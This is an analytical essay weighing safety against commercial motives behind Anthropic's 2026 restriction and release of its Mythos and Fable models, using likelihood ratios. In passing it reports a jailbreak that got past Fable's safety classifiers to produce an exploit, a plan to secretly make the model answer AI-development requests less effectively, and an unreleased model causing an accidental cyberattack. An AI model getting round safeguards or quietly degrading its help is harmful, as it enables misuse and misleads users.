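The model Anthropic released in June was a successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic found only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking tasks. Fable adds classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. The partners got Mythos 5, with some of these filters removed.

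The government imposed its restriction three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

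The government ordered the suspension, but Anthropic chose to protest it. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Ben Thompson of Stratechery asks why a company that considers Mythos so dangerous would fight a government for doing what the company claims to want. Anthropic answered that it favored a power to block unsafe releases under clear legal rules, whereas this order came in a letter without specific reasons. A developer that cared only about safety could make that objection if it believed the jailbreak was harmless, but one that cared only about sales would make it whether or not it believed that, so the protest slightly favors the commercial explanation.

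### Fear of misuse

If Anthropic feared misuse, we would expect it to keep Mythos's dangerous skills from the public until it could block them, and then to accept some lost sales from overly strict filters. Anthropic did much of this. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows. The results Anthropic published at launch showed Fable making no progress on hacking tasks with its filters on, although those tests did not include attempts to get around the filters. Anthropic also sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to the older model. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of dangerous requests, and found none, though Britain's AISI made some progress toward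 one in a short test.

The timing of the safeguards is harder to reconcile with this explanation. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against hacking, which it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". A week later it called Fable's safeguards robust enough for general release. It can't have developed them in a week, and it had doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch.

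One possible reconciliation is that the June 2 post asked for safeguards that were precise as well as strong. Fable's were strong but blocked a lot of legitimate work, and Anthropic may have decided that imprecise filters were good enough for now. It could have decided this out of caution or out of impatience to sell. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and it probably wanted speed at least partly for commercial reasons.

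The danger also has to be one that Mythos added. In April, independent software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). Others doubted that the model was so special, and Thompson mentions people who argued in June that it wasn't powerful enough to justify the government's order.

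Anthropic argued that other models could match what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers. It tested weaker models on the flaws described in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could also identify them. Even its small Haiku 4.5 model could produce the one demonstration of an attack. These results support Anthropic's objection to the order but have little bearing on the April restriction. Amazon had got a filtered model to do routine work on a particular codebase. Searching an entire operating system for unknown flaws and combining several into an attack is much harder. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview did this to the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, without human help. A fair comparison would have a cheaper model search the same code without hints about where to look.

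A company that feared its model should also have assessed it promptly. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* cites two requirements in the scaling policy that took effect the day internal use began. Anthropic had to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant new risks. It published the discussion on April 7, 42 days after internal use began and several weeks after some partners got access.

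The post's author thinks Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment, but finds the 30-day rule too vague to judge because the policy set no deadline for determining how risky a model is. Another forum user defended Anthropic, arguing that "public deployment" naturally means ordinary people can use the model, which they couldn't in April. Others replied that Anthropic's own system card had applied the rule to the April release. The author doubts that the lapse matters much for catastrophic risk. It is also weak evidence of motive, since a sincere company can be disorganized.

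The discussion Anthropic did publish is somewhat better evidence of candor. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk of harmful actions by the model itself "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admits errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and says that this standard of rigor would not be good enough for more capable models. A company that wanted only to look careful would have had little reason to publish these admissions.

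### Scarce computing capacity

A company that cannot serve everyone can ration a model by price or volume and widen access as it adds capacity. Anthropic did this with Fable 5. It included the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks, promised to extend the period "if capacity allows", and then charged by the token. When Fable returned in July, subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for one week. Anthropic was evidently short of capacity in June, or expected to be.

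Compute may have been even scarcer in April. Mythos Preview cost partners five times as much per token as Opus 4.8, and Fable costs 60% less than Mythos Preview. If those prices reflect what the models cost to run, the nine-week wait may have been partly for a model that was cheaper to run.

But in June anyone willing to pay by the token could use Fable, whereas in April Anthropic turned away customers who would have paid the much higher price. Refusing them makes more sense if it feared what some of them would do. A shortage also doesn't explain its choice of partners. For most of the organizations it added on June 2, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a company that has to turn most customers away might choose the ones that make it look responsible.

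That spring, many users complained that ordinary Claude had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of moving computing power to Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, the company acknowledged adjusting how much Claude Code, its programming tool, reasons by default, but denied that computing limits or Mythos had driven the change. The denial is weak evidence, because any company short of capacity would rather not tell its customers, and it concerns Claude Code rather than the decision to restrict Mythos. If the new default was lower, as the complaints suggest, it saved computing power whatever the reason for it, which is mild evidence of a shortage.

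### Distillation and rival developers

Fear of distillation predicts the partners-only release in April but does less to explain the June release, which opened the model to everyone. For that release, Anthropic added a filter that sends suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8. Its stated reason was safety, since it had previously caught large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries, and those models might reach the public without safeguards.

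Fable's other filters already withhold its best answers on hacking and biology, which weakens this reason. Rivals who copy Fable by questioning it would mostly gain its skill at programming and office work, which is what Anthropic sells. Anthropic could reply that general ability brings dangerous skills with it, and Z.ai's surprise at how fast GLM-5.3 learned to hack gives that reply some support. But a company afraid of cheap competitors would want the filter against copying even if every copy were harmless. If a developer motivated only by safety would add this filter with probability 0.4, and one motivated only by revenue would add it with probability 0.8, its presence favors the commercial explanation by 2 to 1.

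Anthropic placed hidden limits on Fable's help with building frontier language models. It planned to alter the prompt or adjust the model's internal workings so that Fable answered such requests less effectively, while Fable's other filters passed requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Researchers objected loudly. On June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible and apologized for the "wrong tradeoff". It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes longer to build, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner.

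Anthropic withdrew only the secrecy of the restriction, and requests that the filter flags still go to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that dropping the restriction altogether would have been much better. Fortune (2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the leading laboratory wants to slow AI that improves itself, it should let everyone else use its best model and stop using that model itself to build AI.

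Howard's proposal separates the motives quite well. A developer worried about the overall pace of AI would limit both its own use and its customers' use. One worried about competitors would limit only its customers' use. Anthropic used Mythos heavily for its own research that summer. The 14-day pause on such use that Amodei announced in November is a small step toward what Howard asked for.

Anthropic's redactions also suggest mixed motives. It cut passages from the *Alignment Risk Update* where publication would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. Several cuts, in passages about training and past models, are labeled "for intellectual property protection". Anthropic said that some outside reviewers would see the missing text and comment on whether it had been right to remove it. That is a better arrangement than most companies offer, but the labels confirm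 that Anthropic was protecting trade secrets as well as withholding dangerous information.

### Publicity before the share offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, it did so days after raising $65 billion. Critics can point out that describing a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity for a company preparing to sell shares.

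The dates fit this explanation badly. Anthropic restricted the model 55 days before the filing and released it to the public eight days after. If it was using scarcity to impress investors, it gave up the scarcity just as the sale approached. It also used the model for six weeks without announcing it. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Fortune learned of the model from a leak in March, so Anthropic hadn't planned the first burst of publicity.

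A company seeking headlines could also have gotten them for less money by announcing the danger in April and selling the model in May. The $100 million in free usage that Anthropic gave partners was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Anthropic valued the credits at its own prices and didn't disclose the cost of serving them.

The share offering explains Fable's release better than it explains the restriction. Investors want to see revenue, and a new flagship brings it in. But Fable was on sale for only about three days in the first half of the year, so the half-year figures in the October prospectus include very little of its revenue. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released the model then because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Both explanations could be true, and a pending share sale gives a company a reason to become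 confident in its guardrails sooner.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic said in April that attackers would soon have similar models, so the people who maintain important software needed to find and fix its flaws first. If that was the motive, we would expect Anthropic to have chosen partners whose software many people depend on, helped them use the model, and kept its hacking skills from the public while they worked. It did all three. It gave $4 million to open-source security groups in addition to the credits, and partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within two months. In June it added companies in power, water and healthcare.

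Giving defenders a head start explains who got access better than it explains when the restriction ended. Anthropic wrote on June 2 that the difficulty was now checking and repairing flaws fast enough, rather than finding them. If repairs had set the timetable, Anthropic would have waited for them, or at least mentioned their progress when it released Fable. It cited its own filters instead. The filters did preserve the defenders' advantage after June 9, since the public version would not help with hacking.

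Helping defenders also served Anthropic's commercial interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services, and a generous free trial for large companies is a common sales tactic. Anthropic later made the arrangement part of its product line. By October it offered security professionals three tiers of access with fewer filters and had a separate product, Claude Security, for scanning code. Selling defensive tools doesn't make the original concern insincere, but the program would have been worthwhile even to a company without that concern.

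### The September filters and Model 2

Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its hacking filters would interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often. Its biology filters, which it had already revised, now blocked 85% fewer harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Customers had been complaining about the interruptions. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that they were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* contrasts the change with OpenAI's announcement the same day that it would limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

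Both explanations predict the change, since Anthropic had promised in June to narrow the filters. How Anthropic made the change is more telling. A filter that gets better at recognizing harmless requests can interrupt less without letting anything dangerous through. But Anthropic attributed part of the improvement on hacking requests to Fable 5.1 now helping anyone look for vulnerabilities, though it still refused to write attacks. In April, the ability to find flaws had been half of the reason for keeping Mythos from the public.

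A safety motive can explain why Anthropic loosened the filters that annoyed customers, because free models had improved over the summer and the marginal risk of letting the public look for flaws had fallen. GLM-5.3's weights, for example, were already available to anyone. But the same release tightened Anthropic's protection against distillation by competitors. New customers who build directly on the model can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the transcript of Claude's reasoning, a trick that copiers had used to extract that reasoning. However, the new rule will also break some customers' software.

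Anthropic's change to data retention gives the cynics less support. In June Thompson had expected Anthropic to start training on the data it kept for 30 days unless the policy drove customers away. In September Anthropic instead announced a system that leaves the data in storage the customer controls, which gives up what he thought it wanted. Until that system is ready, though, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention at all. In June Anthropic had presented retention as a necessary defense against new jailbreaks and acknowledged that customers disliked it. Waiving it for months suggests that their objections had considerable influence.

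Model 2 looks at first like a second case of withholding a dangerous model. Anthropic's August report described it as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. The same report raised the estimated risk of serious harm from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-written summary, combines these facts into a claim that Anthropic would not release Model 2 because of the risks.

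Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). This explanation is credible because Anthropic could have taken credit for caution and didn't. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Model 2's improvement over Mythos 5 was much smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so it may not have been worth launching. Eighteen days later, Anthropic released another model it rated more capable than Mythos 5, as Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and as Fable 5.1 to everyone, so it had no general objection to releasing something stronger.

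Keeping Model 2 inside the company doesn't remove the danger that the August report emphasized either. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for programming and generating data, and SiliconANGLE reports that an unreleased model carried out one of the company's recent accidental cyberattacks. Model 2 should count as neutral evidence, but an outsider who trusted the AI-written summary would wrongly have counted it as evidence of a safety motive.

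### Combining the evidence

The table sets out illustrative probabilities for a developer with only a safety motive and one with only a commercial motive.

| Observation | Safety alone | Commerce alone | Likelihood ratio for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the weights closed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Made the public wait nine weeks | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Filtered out distillation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Released once it judged its safeguards ready | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

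Multiplying the ratios gives 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5. Someone who began at even odds should now think a safety motive is 1.5 times as likely as a commercial one, which is a probability of 60%.

As in the earlier delay calculation, a commercial developer waits only if it is short of computing capacity, and the table uses a 50% chance of a shortage. If Anthropic was certainly short of capacity, the ratio for the wait is 1, the product is 0.75 and the probability that the motive was safety falls to 43%. If the chance of a shortage was only 25%, the ratio is 4, the product is 3 and the probability rises to 75%.

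The estimate should be closer to 43% for someone who gives more weight to the rationing of Fable in June, and closer to 75% for someone who gives more weight to Anthropic's refusal of paying customers in April, when it could have charged them more instead. Records of how much spare capacity Anthropic had that spring would change the estimate more than any of the company's statements.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one already takes account of the earlier observations. Suppose a defender of Anthropic splits the wait into two halves and gives each a ratio of 2. The product for the wait becomes 4, and the probability that the motive was safety rises to 75% without any new fact. This is a mistake because a commercial developer that waited through the first half must have been short of capacity, so it would very probably have waited through the second half too. The second half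 therefore has a ratio of about 1, and the ratio for the whole wait is still 2.

Critics can make the same mistake with the distillation filter, the limits on AI-development requests and the tighter rules of September, which all disadvantage rivals. Counting each as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 multiplies the odds of a safety motive by 0.125 and lowers its probability to 27%. But once a company has decided not to help its rivals, for whatever reason, the later measures are nearly certain to follow. If the second and third measures each have a ratio of 0.9, the probability is about 55%, close to the 60% obtained by counting only the first.

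Dependence between the wait and the release also affects the 43% figure. A capacity shortage that explains the wait would also explain the release date, since a commercial developer would release the model when capacity arrived and could describe its safeguards as ready at any time. The ratio of 1.5 for the release should then fall toward 1, as should the ratio for the wait. If the release ratio reaches 1, the product is 0.5 and the probability that safety was the motive is 33%.

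These figures leave out a developer with ample safety and commercial motives. Suppose it would wait and release like the cautious developer but filter distillation like the commercial one. If all three developers are equally likely at the outset, the table's probabilities give 55% to both motives, 27% to safety alone and 18% to commerce alone. This assumes that commercial pressure would never have cut the wait short. If it would have done so half the time, the figures become 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%.
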